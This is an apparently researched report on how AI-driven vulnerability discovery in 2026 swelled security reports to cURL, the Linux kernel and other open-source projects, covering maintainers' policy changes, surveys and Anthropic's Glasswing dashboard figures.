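After a quiet period, AISLE sent 29 reports in the last week of August. When Stenberg sent out *Daniel's week* of 5 September, he had a long queue of reports, most of them from AISLE. A week later he had emptied the inbox, confirmed thirteen vulnerabilities and written an advisory for each. By the time he sent out the 13 September issue, he had half a dozen new reports to assess.

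In *Daniel's week* of 25 September, when 22 confirmed vulnerabilities were waiting, Daniel Stenberg wrote that he didn't think the team could manage many more in one release cycle. There were two more by the 9 October issue.

One of these, reported by Anthropic, was much more serious than the rest. CVE-2026-92392 is a use-after-free, a mistake in which a program keeps using memory it has given up, where an attacker may be able to put something else. It could let an attacker run any code on the victim's machine, though only after "a long series of bad luck", as Stenberg put it in *Daniel's week* of 16 October. The team rated it high severity. According to *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026), the team had published only two others at that level since 2021, the latest in October 2023. To get the fix out sooner, the team cut the release cycle from eight weeks to six.

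The May scan had found no memory errors, but this flaw, a use-after-free, is one. Unless the mistake entered the code after May, the scan missed the most serious flaw anyone had reported in cURL for almost three years. Even with a leading model, a scan that finds few flaws is weak evidence that the code has few.

The table shows the vulnerabilities published with each release since April. The figures come from Stenberg's release notes and emails and from AISLE's count for June.

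| Release | Date in 2026 | Weeks since the previous release | Vulnerabilities | Per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.20.0 | 29 April | 7 | 8 | 1.1 |
| 8.21.0 | 24 June | 8 | 18 | 2.3 |
| 8.22.0 | 2 September | 10, including the July break | 10 | 1.0 |
| 8.23.0 | 14 October | 6 | 24 | 4.0 |
| 8.24.0 | due 9 December | 8 | 19 waiting on 5 December | 2.4 |

In April, Stenberg expected cURL to publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026, and in May he raised that to at least 60. Judging by his running totals, cURL had published about 70 by mid-October and almost 90 counting the December release. Nearly three in ten of the vulnerabilities cURL had ever published by mid-October came out in 2026.

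One company, AISLE, accounts for much of this and says it found 18 of October's 24 vulnerabilities. *A curl audit by Aisle* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the company's engineers found 35 over about a year, more than any other group or person. The peak in the table is therefore largely due to AISLE's decision to search hard in August and September, and the figures could drop just as quickly if the company lost interest.

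The counts also leave out work on older versions. Stenberg spent a week in August backporting 93 fixes to three earlier releases, and the October release required another 55. Only paying customers get these backported versions, so this work helps fund the project.

### Handling minor flaws in public

Within two days of the October release, the team had confirmed five more vulnerabilities. Then, over a weekend and the days that followed, about ten new reports arrived every day, roughly twenty times the 2025 average. Stenberg wrote in *Daniel's week* of 24 October that he had spent most of the week on them and that the number of confirmed flaws had reached thirteen.

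That week, Stenberg (2026) announced in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that the project would stop handling most reports in private. From 26 October, finders were to post low- and medium-severity flaws as public issues on GitHub, and HackerOne would remain for high and critical ones. Over 90% of reports in the past few years had been below high severity. Stenberg described the key maintainers as overloaded and "brought to the brink", and called the change the next step in a survival strategy that might need further ones.

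Stenberg did not expect handling reports in public to reduce the work each one took. This is at odds with Open Source Security's estimate that a report under embargo takes ten times the effort of an ordinary bug. He hoped to spread the work over more people, who could help assess reports, write advisories and check fixes. People using AI already searched each batch of published fixes for mistakes and omissions. If they could do so before a release, the team would have fewer faulty fixes to correct afterwards.

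Attackers can read the issues too. Stenberg (2026) explained in *Scrutinize our assessments* that a flaw is now visible in cURL's repository from the start, but reaches the CVE database, security scanners and other tools only on release day, perhaps several weeks later. The team used to keep quiet about the security purpose of its early fixes, but now anyone can see it. Stenberg accepted this drawback because these flaws are "not terrible".

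The team also became stricter about what it called a vulnerability. AI tools kept reporting flaws that depended on combinations of options nobody was likely to use, or that would occur every time, so any developer would notice them. The team could not ignore all low-severity flaws, because finders can appeal and another organisation can then issue the CVE record, but it began to class more of the far-fetched ones as ordinary bugs.

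### Forty-five findings from Anthropic

cURL signed up for Anthropic's service for scanning open-source projects in late October because Anthropic had found the high-severity flaw, as Stenberg explained in *Daniel's week* of 14 November. On 5 November an automated email reported 45 vulnerabilities, one of medium severity and 44 of low severity. Stenberg copied them to GitHub over several days to soften the effect on the team.

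Stenberg (2026) published the verdicts on 18 November in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. The table compares them with the May scan and with the reports cURL normally receives. The last column is approximate because it combines the confirmed rate from April with a later average for ordinary bugs.

| Maintainers' verdict | Mythos scan, May | Anthropic's findings, November | Usual reports in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
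| Vulnerability | 1 of 5 | 5 of 45 (11%) | About 15% |
| Ordinary bug | 1 of 5 | 36 of 45 (80%) | About 43% |
| Neither | 3 of 5 | 4 of 45 (9%) | About 42% |

Of the 45 November findings, 41 pointed to a real problem, compared with fewer than six in ten of the usual reports. But the scanner called nearly everything a vulnerability. In one case, its proposed patch would have created the flaw it warned about.

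cURL's stricter standard accounts for part of this. Some of the 36 ordinary bugs might have passed as low-severity vulnerabilities in the spring, so the fall from 15% to 11% doesn't show that reports had got worse.

Even so, cURL's maintainers kept the scanner's severity rating for only four of the 45 findings, whereas the experts Anthropic hired in April agreed exactly with Mythos Preview's ratings in 89% of the cases they reviewed. The maintainers lowered the one medium rating to low and decided that the other forty findings were not vulnerabilities. The scanner may use a different model, and the two groups judged different code. But whether a minor bug counts as a vulnerability depends heavily on who decides, and each one that maintainers accept requires an advisory, a CVE record and several backports.

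In September, AISLE sent cURL 160 bugs, many with patches, that it had found while looking for vulnerabilities, and stated that they were not security problems. The maintainers chose which ones to fix, in any order and with no deadline. Anthropic's 36 ordinary bugs, by contrast, went through a security assessment first because of how the scanner had labelled them.

The team still dealt with the November findings quickly. Thirteen days after the email, it had addressed all but eleven of the reported bugs. A few of the proposed patches were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to read an overlong report and write the fix. The project's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* now asks people to explain problems briefly, in their own "human voice". Stenberg pointed out that users had never run into most of these bugs. He was glad to have them fixed, but thought the project might reconsider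 taking part if the findings stayed so trivial.

### New contributors and the position in December

More people began contributing code. The April release contained code from 28 authors, 12 of them new to the project. The September release had 43, of whom 29 were new. By 21 November, according to *Daniel's week*, cURL had accepted code from over 200 people in 2026, more than in any previous year. Only fourteen people had contributed at least ten changes each that year, and five of them were newcomers.

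Stenberg credited AI tools with giving newcomers help and confidence, and thought the public security issues gave them more places to start. But the rise began before the policy changed, so the change can't fully explain it.

The new contributors also created work for the maintainers. Some sent long AI-generated explanations of changes that Stenberg suspected they didn't understand. In October, the team limited each contributor to two open proposals at a time. Maintainers still approve every change by hand, and Stenberg was spending more time on reviews. New contributors mostly write fixes, which was already the quick part of the job. Unless they also learn to assess reports, they save the maintainers less work than one might expect from so many people.

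The rush eased somewhat in November. Eight reports arrived in the week to 21 November, and none described a vulnerability. Then another 25 findings came from Anthropic's scanner, all of low severity. According to *Daniel's week* of 5 December, the team postponed them until after the 9 December release, which had 19 vulnerabilities and 43 backported patches waiting. Stenberg added that reports had become harder to count now that most go straight to GitHub.

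The records best fit a team that is busy but still within its capacity. It emptied its inbox in September, assessed 45 findings in under two weeks, and normally fixes a confirmed vulnerability in the next release. But it also controlled the size of its queue by closing the inbox for a month, pausing assessments for several days before releases, and making it harder for a bug to count as a vulnerability. It let other work wait, too. If the March rules had still applied, the October rush might well have left a lasting backlog.

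### Whether cURL is running out of flaws

Stenberg's *Approaching zero bugs?*, published on 30 April, proposed a test of whether AI tools were close to finding every bug. If they were, reported flaws should get younger, because only recent mistakes would be left, and the number of bug fixes should drop. cURL tracks the age of its vulnerabilities, but not of its ordinary bugs. Neither the average nor the median age had begun to fall, and neither had the rate of bug fixes. Stenberg concluded that cURL was not close to zero bugs, but warned that one project's data were very weak evidence about software in general.

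Nothing since then has clearly changed that answer. In June, AISLE reported the oldest security flaw yet found in cURL. The rate of bug fixes fell at first, from 5.8 per day before the April release to 4.7 before the June release and 4.3 over the summer. It then rose to at least 7.2 per day in the first 23 days of the next cycle.

But the summer figure includes the July break, and the rise came while AISLE was searching the code intensively. The rate depends heavily on how hard people look and how much time maintainers have, so it is a poor measure of how many bugs remain. The age of newly found flaws seems a better measure, although it can also be misleading when a new tool is used on old code that nobody had examined closely.

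A search for vulnerabilities can easily seem finished when it isn't, as happened with cURL in August. On 24 August, Stenberg posted that Mythos reported no further findings in cURL and that Codex Security showed an empty list. Three vulnerabilities were then waiting for the next release. AISLE ran its own system and sent 29 reports within days, and cURL published six of them as low-severity vulnerabilities on 2 September. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) presented this as a six-to-zero win over the large AI companies.

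Fort works for AISLE and was advertising its product, but the comparison is better evidence than most advertising because Stenberg had published the empty results beforehand and cURL's own team judged the new reports. Within weeks, Anthropic itself found the high-severity flaw, and in November its scanner found five more vulnerabilities. The list was empty in August because particular tools, used in a particular way, could find nothing more.

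More encouragingly, Stenberg noted in his October slides that new findings tended to be less serious, as one would expect if years of searching had removed the worst flaws first. CVE-2026-92392 is a major exception, and one such flaw can matter more to users than dozens of minor ones.

### What is unusual about cURL

cURL had an easier time than most small projects would have with the same reports. It has a full-time lead, a security team of seven, paying customers and decades of careful testing. If these people came close to their limit, a maintainer who works alone in the evenings would probably pass it much sooner. That maintainer could close the inbox for a month just as cURL did, but might have nobody to share the reports with afterwards.

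Most projects may never receive as many reports as cURL, however. cURL is famous, so security companies can use it to show off their tools, as AISLE did in both of its articles, and Stenberg's posts draw more attention to it. An obscure library with the same number of flaws might receive no reports, which would spare its maintainer the work but leave its users exposed.

cURL's flaws are probably untypical as well. Five outside audits and several AI tools had already checked its code by October. Stenberg expected any project that had not yet used such tools to find a "huge number" of flaws and bugs. A first scan of another project could therefore find flaws that are more serious and easier to find than cURL's recent ones, and a higher share of the reports might be valid.

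As in any project, Stenberg and his colleagues decide what counts as a vulnerability, and he reports the confirmed rate. But the team changed its standard in the autumn, so rates from before and after aren't quite comparable. His posts also give no systematic figures for the hours spent on each report or the time from report to release. They clearly show that the work grew, but it is much less clear from them whether fixes became slower.

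Nor can they show how much of the later increase came from Mythos Preview or GPT-5.4-Cyber, because finders rarely name the model they used.

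## Testimony: what other projects and surveys of maintainers report

Few projects keep records as detailed as cURL's. For most others, the evidence is what maintainers have said on mailing lists, to journalists or in surveys. This testimony covers the hours maintainers work and the strain they feel, which vulnerability databases leave out. But it comes from people who chose to speak up, and they may be the ones with the most to complain about.

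### The Linux kernel's security list

The Linux kernel has far more code than cURL and far more maintainers. People who find serious flaws report them to the maintainers of the affected code and to a private mailing list, where security officers help check them.

Willy Tarreau, who helps run that list, said in a comment that Willison (2026) reproduced on 3 April that it had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier. This rose to about ten a week over the past year, an increase Tarreau attributed to AI slop. Since the start of 2026, the list had been receiving five to ten reports a day.

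That makes 25 to 70 reports a week, depending on whether weekends count, or roughly ten to thirty times the old level. cURL was receiving about eight a week in April. But the kernel has 40 million lines of code, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*, over 200 times as many as the May scan of cURL covered. Per line of code, cURL was therefore receiving at least 25 times as many reports as the kernel. The comparison is rough, because some kernel reports never pass through the security list, but it suggests that the amount of code has little to do with where finders send their reports.

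Tarreau's figures predate the announcements of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.4-Cyber, so those models can hardly account for the rise.

The reports had also improved. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases, said in The Register's *Linux kernel czar says AI bug reports aren't slop anymore* (2026) that "the world switched" about a month before the interview. Until then, the kernel team had found the slop "kind of funny" because the team had plenty of people to reject it. Tarreau wrote that once most reports were correct, the team had to bring in more maintainers. This fits the queue model, in which a valid report takes much more time than a false one.

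A "correct" report may still describe an ordinary bug rather than a vulnerability. According to the Linux kernel's guide for reporters, *Security bugs*, most of what reaches the security team is ordinary bugs. The senders don't know the kernel's threat model, which defines which attackers the kernel has to withstand and which it can ignore.

Some reports are wrong. Kroah-Hartman's August slides, *LLMs and the kernel security process*, put the error rate of even the best models at a quarter. Samuel's (2026) summary of the talk, *L'efficacité des LLMs pour la recherche de vulnérabilités*, puts it at a quarter to a third. If the reports that maintainers receive are wrong at the same rate, about 70% describe a real bug, and only a minority of all reports describe a vulnerability. cURL's usual reports are similar, with just under 60% pointing to something real and about 15% to a vulnerability.

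The kernel has many maintainers, but each looks after particular parts of the code, so a handful of them can end up with most of the work. The abstract for *LLMs and the kernel security process*, a keynote at the networking developers' conference Netdev, describes the networking subsystem as "taking the brunt" of the reports.

### Duplicates, and the rule that AI-found bugs are public

Tarreau also described daily duplicate reports, which were new to the list. Two people would report the same bug, found with slightly different tools or perhaps the same one. Searching had become cheap enough for many people to do at once. Kroah-Hartman's slides give the example of "someone" who analysed 200 targets in three days for $10,000. The search produced 108 verified critical findings, at about $93 each.

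In May, Linus Torvalds, who leads the Linux kernel project, called its security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable". Because the list is private, reporters can't see what others have already sent. Maintainers spent their time sorting through duplicates and pointing people to fixes merged weeks earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing*.

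Torvalds had already proposed a rule on 6 May that any security bug found by AI is public. He argued that a bug found with "more or less standard AI tools" almost by definition "IS NOT SECRET", though he admitted that the state of his inbox might have influenced him. Kroah-Hartman agreed "violently" two days later. He wrote that the kernel's normal public process for bugs works very well, especially when a report comes with a fix, and that using it was the only way to handle the influx.

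In *Documentation*, a reply in the same mailing-list thread, Peisach (2026) objected that even if anyone could find a bug, somebody still has to look for it, and publishing it draws the attention of many people who would never have searched. Peisach's example was Dirty Frag, a kernel flaw whose details went up on GitHub, along with a dedicated website, before there was a patch. Peisach also argued that the rule's logic would make every bug in open-source code public, however it was found, and asked whether the rule could at least be temporary, since the code contains a limited number of bugs.

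Kroah-Hartman attributed the duplicates to AI companies feeding their models' findings back into the models, which makes the findings public. That seems unlikely to produce duplicates on the same day, since training and releasing a model takes much longer. Similar models given the same code and similar instructions would find the same bugs even without that feedback. Torvalds's argument works with either explanation.

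How much the rule gives away depends on how often people find the same bug independently. The five to ten daily reports included duplicates every day, so at least a tenth of them were probably duplicates. That is high compared with the older estimate that others rediscover 5.7% of privately held flaws in a year, though most bugs may still have had only one known finder. But attackers don't report what they find, so the duplicates understate how many people know about a bug.

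The rule the developers adopted is broader than Torvalds's argument because it covers every bug found with AI assistance, whether or not the tools were standard. Treating a flaw as public makes sense if it turns up in one cheap run. The case is weaker for a flaw that took a thousand runs, or that only a restricted model such as Mythos Preview could find, because few other people could have repeated the search.

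The kernel project also had a shorter period of secrecy to give up than most projects. Its developers would delay releasing a finished fix by at most 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases. The 90-day period common elsewhere starts when a flaw is reported rather than when the fix is ready, but it still keeps most flaws secret for much longer.

### The November version of the rule

In late November, Torvalds merged a revision of the guide that Tarreau had prepared. Under the revised guide, as Pogorelec (2026) describes it in *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules*, people who find a bug with AI publicly post the fix and a description of it, leaving out how to exploit the bug. They send the report privately to the maintainers, with the reproducer (the code or steps that trigger the bug). Keeping the whole matter private "would protect nobody", according to the guide.

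This partly answers Peisach. Under the new procedure, the patch makes the flaw public, whereas the public learned of Dirty Frag before a patch existed. But users are still exposed during the patch gap.

Public fixes also get better testing. Several parts of the kernel run automatic tests on fixes posted to their mailing lists, and an automated tool called Sashiko reviews them. *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* (Rudra, 2026) explains that a fix a finder hands over privately misses these checks and ends up on the public lists later anyway.

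Most of the other rules are about saving maintainers' time:

- A newcomer sends one report and waits until someone confirms that it is in good shape before sending any more.
- Reporters have to answer questions within 7 days, or the maintainers will probably drop the report.
- Every report names an exact kernel version, because many describe bugs that somebody has already fixed.
- Finders who use AI test the reproducer and the proposed patch themselves. If the tool can't produce a working reproducer, they should doubt the finding.
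- Bugs in files that nobody has touched for over a year and that have a single maintainer need no private report, since such code probably has hardly any users left.

Kernel developers can deal with little-used code even more simply by removing it. Kroah-Hartman removed one old driver, vme_user, after reports of AI-found bugs in it. Removal ends the reports for good, but it only works for code that almost nobody needs.

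It is too early to tell whether the November rules reduce the work. Tarreau suspects that many reporters never read the guide, because two other kernel documents also gave the list's address. The revision removed both references.

### Signs of relief at the kernel

Besides changing the rules, the security team found funding for a full-time developer to help with the list and started asking for a fix with each report. Asking for a fix moves the work of writing a first patch to the finder, which is close to what Pesoli and colleagues recommend. According to Samuel, it also filters reports, because telling real bugs from false ones takes a great deal of skill with the code.

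In September, maintainers were still describing themselves as "completely overwhelmed", according to Tom's Hardware. Two months later, Torvalds thought the worst of what The Register called the "patchpocalypse" might be over, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026). That week's test version was large partly because he had been too busy to include some code in the previous one. His judgement was about patches, and is little evidence of the number of reports on the security list.

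AI now also writes some of the fixes. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* reports that there were more AI-written fixes than bug reports for BPF, the part of the Linux kernel that runs small programs inside it. Maintainers who receive a fix only have to review it instead of writing it themselves.

Kroah-Hartman expected "a rough 18 months" and compared the situation to the arrival of earlier bug-finding tools, which also exposed a large batch of old bugs at first. Tarreau similarly guessed in March that people were probably reporting bugs faster than developers were writing new ones, so the kernel could be working through a long backlog. rgmoore (2026), in *Significant raise of reports*, replied that this required developers to examine new code just as closely before merging it, since AI could otherwise help write new bugs as well as find old ones.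 Daily duplicate reports are consistent with a limited supply of easily found bugs, but they don't show how close that supply is to running out.

### Projects with fewer people

Tekton is a tool for automatically building and testing software on Kubernetes. In the abstract of a talk for Open Source Summit Europe (2026), its maintainers wrote that their vulnerability inbox "suddenly exploded" early in the year. They received more security reports in four months than in all previous years combined. The reports were detailed and came with working reproducers, and many were valid.

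The size of this load is hard to judge without the counts. A project that had only ever received five reports could say the same after six more. But the timing and quality match what cURL and the kernel reported, including a rise that began before April.

The existing maintainers of Mbed TLS, a library that cURL can use for encrypted connections, will stop work on it from April 2027, according to an announcement that Stenberg quoted in October. He thought a new team with the necessary skill was unlikely to appear by then, and that without one cURL might drop support for the library by the summer.

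The Mbed TLS case shows how much can depend on one group of maintainers, but it isn't evidence either way about how AI reports affect maintainers. The sentence he quoted gives only a date, and maintainers also leave because they change jobs or lose funding.

People who maintain a project alone have given even less direct testimony. Torvalds spoke up for them in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds on How AI is Impacting the Hunt for Linux Kernel*, warning that a flood of reports can cause burnout in small teams. He singled out the reporter who "has done a drive-by" and never answers when a maintainer asks for more information. His warning is plausible, but he leads one of the best-supported projects there is. Solo maintainers have less time to write about their workload, and some may have given up without announcing it, in which case the available accounts would be too optimistic. Others may have received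 no reports and so have nothing to tell. Their absence would make the accounts too gloomy, and nobody knows which group is larger.

Open-source foundations have very unequal incomes, so the same donation can make much more difference to some than to others. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports on an article by six authors for the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body. The article compares the Linux Foundation's income of $292 million in 2024 with the $2.4 million of the Apache Software Foundation, whose projects run on volunteer labour and sponsorships. Anthropic's gift of $1.5 million to Apache in April was worth over 60% of a year's income, while the $2.5 million that went through the Linux Foundation was worth less than 1%.

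The six authors also pointed out that numbers for open source as a whole are hard to collect, because each project governs itself.

### Code contributions are a different burden

Some of the testimony about AI overload concerns pull requests (proposed code changes) and has little to do with vulnerabilities. Home Assistant, which is home automation software, receives and accepts many pull requests. In frenck.dev's *Open source was not ready for AI-speed contributions*, one of its maintainers welcomed the help but wrote that the queue was growing and that "we are not winning yet."

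AI makes it much faster to write a first version of a change, but someone still has to check how it behaves, consider unusual cases and maintain the code for years. frenck.dev compares a contributor who uses AI to someone who rents an excavator to dig a swimming pool and then needs a professional to repair the garden.

A maintainer can postpone an unwanted feature or refuse a whole category of contributions. Gentoo, a Linux distribution, forbids contributions made with AI language tools, and NetBSD, another operating system, requires written approval for AI-generated code. Home Assistant's maintainer prefers to ask whether contributors understand their work and take responsibility for it. Maintainers have less choice about vulnerability reports, because if they ignore a valid one, the flaw remains and an attacker may find it too.

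Vulnerability reports and code changes overlap when somebody sends a fix for a vulnerability, as the kernel's developers now ask finders to do. So when a maintainer complains of too many AI-generated changes, some of those changes may be valuable security fixes.

### The Linux Foundation's survey on AI slop

The Linux Foundation surveyed 234 open-source contributors and maintainers about AI-assisted code, and *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) summarised the results in October. Respondents estimated that about one in four of the changes they receive are low quality or AI-generated. In projects with more than 50 contributors, the estimate was close to one in three.

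"Low quality or AI-generated" also includes good code written with AI, so the figures don't measure slop alone. They are also estimates from memory. Even if the 234 respondents had been a random sample, the margin of error for a percentage of all respondents would be about 6 points either way, and larger for maintainers or big projects alone.

Complaints about slow reviews were most common in large projects, contrary to the idea that small teams suffer most. Maintainers of large projects also reported the fastest growth in submissions, gave the highest estimates of slop, and named burnout as their main worry, while those of smaller projects named code quality. One explanation is that well-known projects attract more contributions than their extra reviewers can handle. But a project with 50 contributors may still have only two or three people who approve changes.

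The respondents also reported that AI roughly halved the time they spent writing code and cut review time by more than 40%. These estimates may be too generous, and about one in five developers said AI slowed them down on the most complex tasks. Even if the estimates are right, the review queue can still grow, because contributors working the same hours could send twice as many changes while reviewers could handle only about 1.7 times as many.

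Three in four maintainers use AI to help check incoming contributions, usually to summarise a change or look for errors in its logic. Roughly one project in three has written rules permitting AI-assisted contributions, and a tenth ban them. In projects without rules, maintainers tend to trust familiar contributors or review the code themselves, though roughly one in four do no such checking. Six in ten contributors said they reviewed every line of AI-generated code and tested it thoroughly before submitting it. About one in five contributors never mention that they used AI.

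Most maintainers agreed that AI makes it easier for newcomers to join, but more thought new contributors needed extra mentoring than thought they needed less. cURL's maintainers had a similar experience with newcomers.

The survey supports the claim that maintainers are under strain and that AI-assisted work adds to it. But none of these figures counts vulnerability reports, so the survey can't show how much of the strain comes from valid security findings, or whether flaws are going unfixed for longer.

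### The survey of security teams

A second Linux Foundation survey, *State of AI Impact on Software Security and Cybersecurity 2026*, focuses more on vulnerabilities than the first but less on maintainers. In the summer, its researchers questioned 308 people who work on security in companies and open-source projects. OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) presents the main results. Its author, Abby Kearns, is the chief executive of ActiveState, one of the survey's sponsors.

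The survey asked respondents how concerned they were about several AI-related threats and how prepared they felt for each. Concern exceeded preparedness for every threat. The gap was largest for the automated creation of exploits, followed closely by keeping up with large numbers of component updates. Keeping up with updates worried 83% of respondents, while 44% felt prepared for it and 43% were already dealing with it.

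Most of these people receive fixes from open-source projects. When a project such as cURL publishes 24 vulnerabilities at once, they have to decide whether to update and then test that nothing breaks. The most common reasons for postponing a fix were the risk of breaking something (28%) and lack of time (22%). Both apply when a fix already exists, so the answers mainly describe the patch gap rather than a shortage of fixes from maintainers.

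AI coding tools also add to this work, because each outside component they introduce brings its own updates. In 60% of the organisations and projects, these tools had increased the number of outside components in the code, while 16% reported a decrease. More than half (58%) said they were releasing code faster than they could review it for security.

30% of teams had a dedicated team or role for AI threats. Of those, 43% fixed most new alerts right away, compared with 23% of teams without one. The gap is too large to be chance in a random sample of this size, but the survey report warns that such differences are correlations. A company that can afford a dedicated role can probably also afford more people to install fixes. Kearns also recommends getting components from a vetted source, advice that suits ActiveState's business.

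## Programme ledgers: what the AI discovery programmes' own counts show

Maintainers know about the reports they receive, but not how many more flaws a finder has yet to report or what other projects did with their reports. The organisations that search open-source code with AI can count both, and a few publish the results. Anthropic's figures are the most detailed and the most disputed, partly because Anthropic can truthfully claim either tens of thousands of flaws or a few hundred from the same programme.

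### From a suspected flaw to a released fix

A discovery programme starts with candidates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as every distinct crash or "vulnerability hypothesis" that its Claude models produced, before any triage. Six outside security firms then check some of these candidates. The firms reproduce the problem, decide whether the bug is real, rate its severity and write a report for the maintainer. Anthropic also sends some candidates straight to maintainers without this check, for instance when a maintainer asks for everything. The maintainer may then reply and may release a fix.

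Anthropic (2026) publishes a count for each step on a public dashboard. The table compares the counts from the dashboard's launch on 22 May with those from 2 November.

| Step | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by experts | 1,752 (only those the model rated high or critical) | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 (same group) | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
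| Fix released | 97 | 629 |

The report count includes findings that nobody checked, so the reports aren't a subset of the confirmed findings. By November, 1,862 reports had gone through the security firms and 3,225 had gone out directly.

A headline total may come from any of these rows, or from different code. In October, The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reported at least 129,000 flaws verified through Project Glasswing, over three times the number of candidates on the dashboard a few weeks later. The dashboard covers only open-source projects. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that it omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products. Those flaws presumably make up most of the 129,000.

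The word "disclosed" can also mislead. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, quotes Anthropic's statement that it had "disclosed 1,596 vulnerabilities". Anthropic meant that it had told the maintainers, not that it had made the details public.

### Glasswing's results in May

By late May, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model rated 6,202 of its 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities as high or critical severity. Experts, nearly all from the outside firms, assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. According to Anthropic, 90.6% of the assessed candidates were real, and 62.4% were real and of high or critical severity.

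The first figure is impressive for a model working without supervision, although Anthropic paid the people who checked. The second is less flattering, because the experts downgraded 493 of the 1,587 real flaws (31%) to medium or low severity. The 89% agreement on severity that Anthropic reported in April now looks too optimistic, at least for flaws the model considers serious. Maintainers seem stricter still. KIberblick mentions an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

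Anthropic multiplied the 62.4% by all 6,202 candidates to predict nearly 3,900 serious flaws in open-source code. This assumes that the unchecked candidates are as likely to be serious flaws as the checked ones. If the firms checked the most convincing candidates first, the real number is lower.

Some of the flaws were serious. Mythos Preview built an exploit for wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. The exploit let an attacker forge certificates, which would have made a fake bank website look legitimate to visitors. wolfSSL's developers have since fixed the flaw.

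Few of the other projects had released fixes by then. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 flaws of high or critical severity, of which maintainers had fixed 75, or 14%. It had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. Most reports were still well within the usual 90-day window. Some maintainers release fixes without an advisory, so Anthropic had to search for those fixes with Claude and probably missed some. Maintainers were also overloaded. Several told Anthropic they had very little capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly.

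Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found "something fishy about the data". He objected that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic expected people to trust it without seeing the details. Delaying publication of the details is less strange than he suggests, since details of unpatched flaws would help attackers, but it left outsiders unable to check most of the figures.

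### From May to November

At least the first of Anthropic's reasons should have become less of a problem over time. By 2 November, maintainers had fixed 629 of the 5,087 reported flaws, or 12%, up from 6% in May.

The number of reports without a fix also nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458, even though the share fixed doubled. Over those 23 weeks, reports rose by about 150 a week and fixes by about 23. A backlog would grow if reports exceeded maintainers' capacity, but these reports are spread across 680 projects with separate queues, and some projects may be keeping up easily. Some reports will also never need a fix, because the finding is wrong or the maintainer decides that the bug doesn't matter.

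Maintainers had responded to 3,635 of the reports, so at least 3,000 had a response but no recorded fix. A response might be a rejection, a question or a promise to investigate, and the dashboard doesn't distinguish between these.

Much of the work also hadn't reached maintainers yet. Well over 25,000 candidates still had to be checked or sent. The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, over three times as many as they had reported. Some of the unreported findings were already known, but Anthropic says it and the firms have confirmed many further bugs that they lack the capacity to report. As in April, a large part of the backlog was with Anthropic rather than volunteers.

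Maintainers may soon have less time to patch flaws before they are disclosed. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), Anthropic plans to adopt a 30-day disclosure period for high- and critical-severity flaws in January 2027. A shorter period puts pressure on maintainers to act without increasing the hours they can spend on fixes.

The dashboard also gives a "true positive rate" of 94.2%. This rate covers only the 6,376 findings that the firms reviewed, about 17% of all candidates. Findings count as valid even if somebody had already reported the bug, or if the maintainer is unlikely to fix it because it falls outside what the project tries to protect against.

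cURL's experience shows how much this definition allows. Of the unchecked findings it received from Anthropic's scanner in November, 91% pointed to a real problem, which is close to the dashboard's rate, but its maintainers accepted only 11% as vulnerabilities.

### Why VulnCheck counted 217 fixes

VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, has followed Glasswing since April. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found that only 217 of 37,966 flaws were marked as fixed. That would be a fix rate of 0.6%, compared with the 12% implied by the dashboard.

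Most of the difference comes from the denominator. Maintainers had not seen most of the 37,966 candidates, so they could not have fixed them. VulnCheck also counted about a third as many fixes as the dashboard's 629, because it used a different record.

In its disclosure ledger, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code computed from the details, for each finding it has reported or plans to report. The hash doesn't reveal the flaw, but if Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company hasn't altered them. This is good evidence of what Anthropic believed it had found, but it isn't evidence that the flaw is real or that anyone has fixed it.

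Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives VulnCheck's breakdown of the ledger on 2 November:

| Status in the ledger | Entries |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 217 |
| Reported to the maintainer, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Duplicate of another Anthropic finding | 1,654 |
| Total | 7,349 |

The dashboard counts a flaw as patched once a fix has landed after the report, whether or not the maintainer replied. The ledger seems to mark a flaw as fixed only after Anthropic reveals its details, which it does when the disclosure window closes. In June, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* found 27 entries marked fixed, when the dashboard showed 97 patches. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* (2026) also counted 27 entries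 with their details revealed. Anthropic generally waits 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, so the ledger will lag behind the dashboard even if everyone follows the rules.

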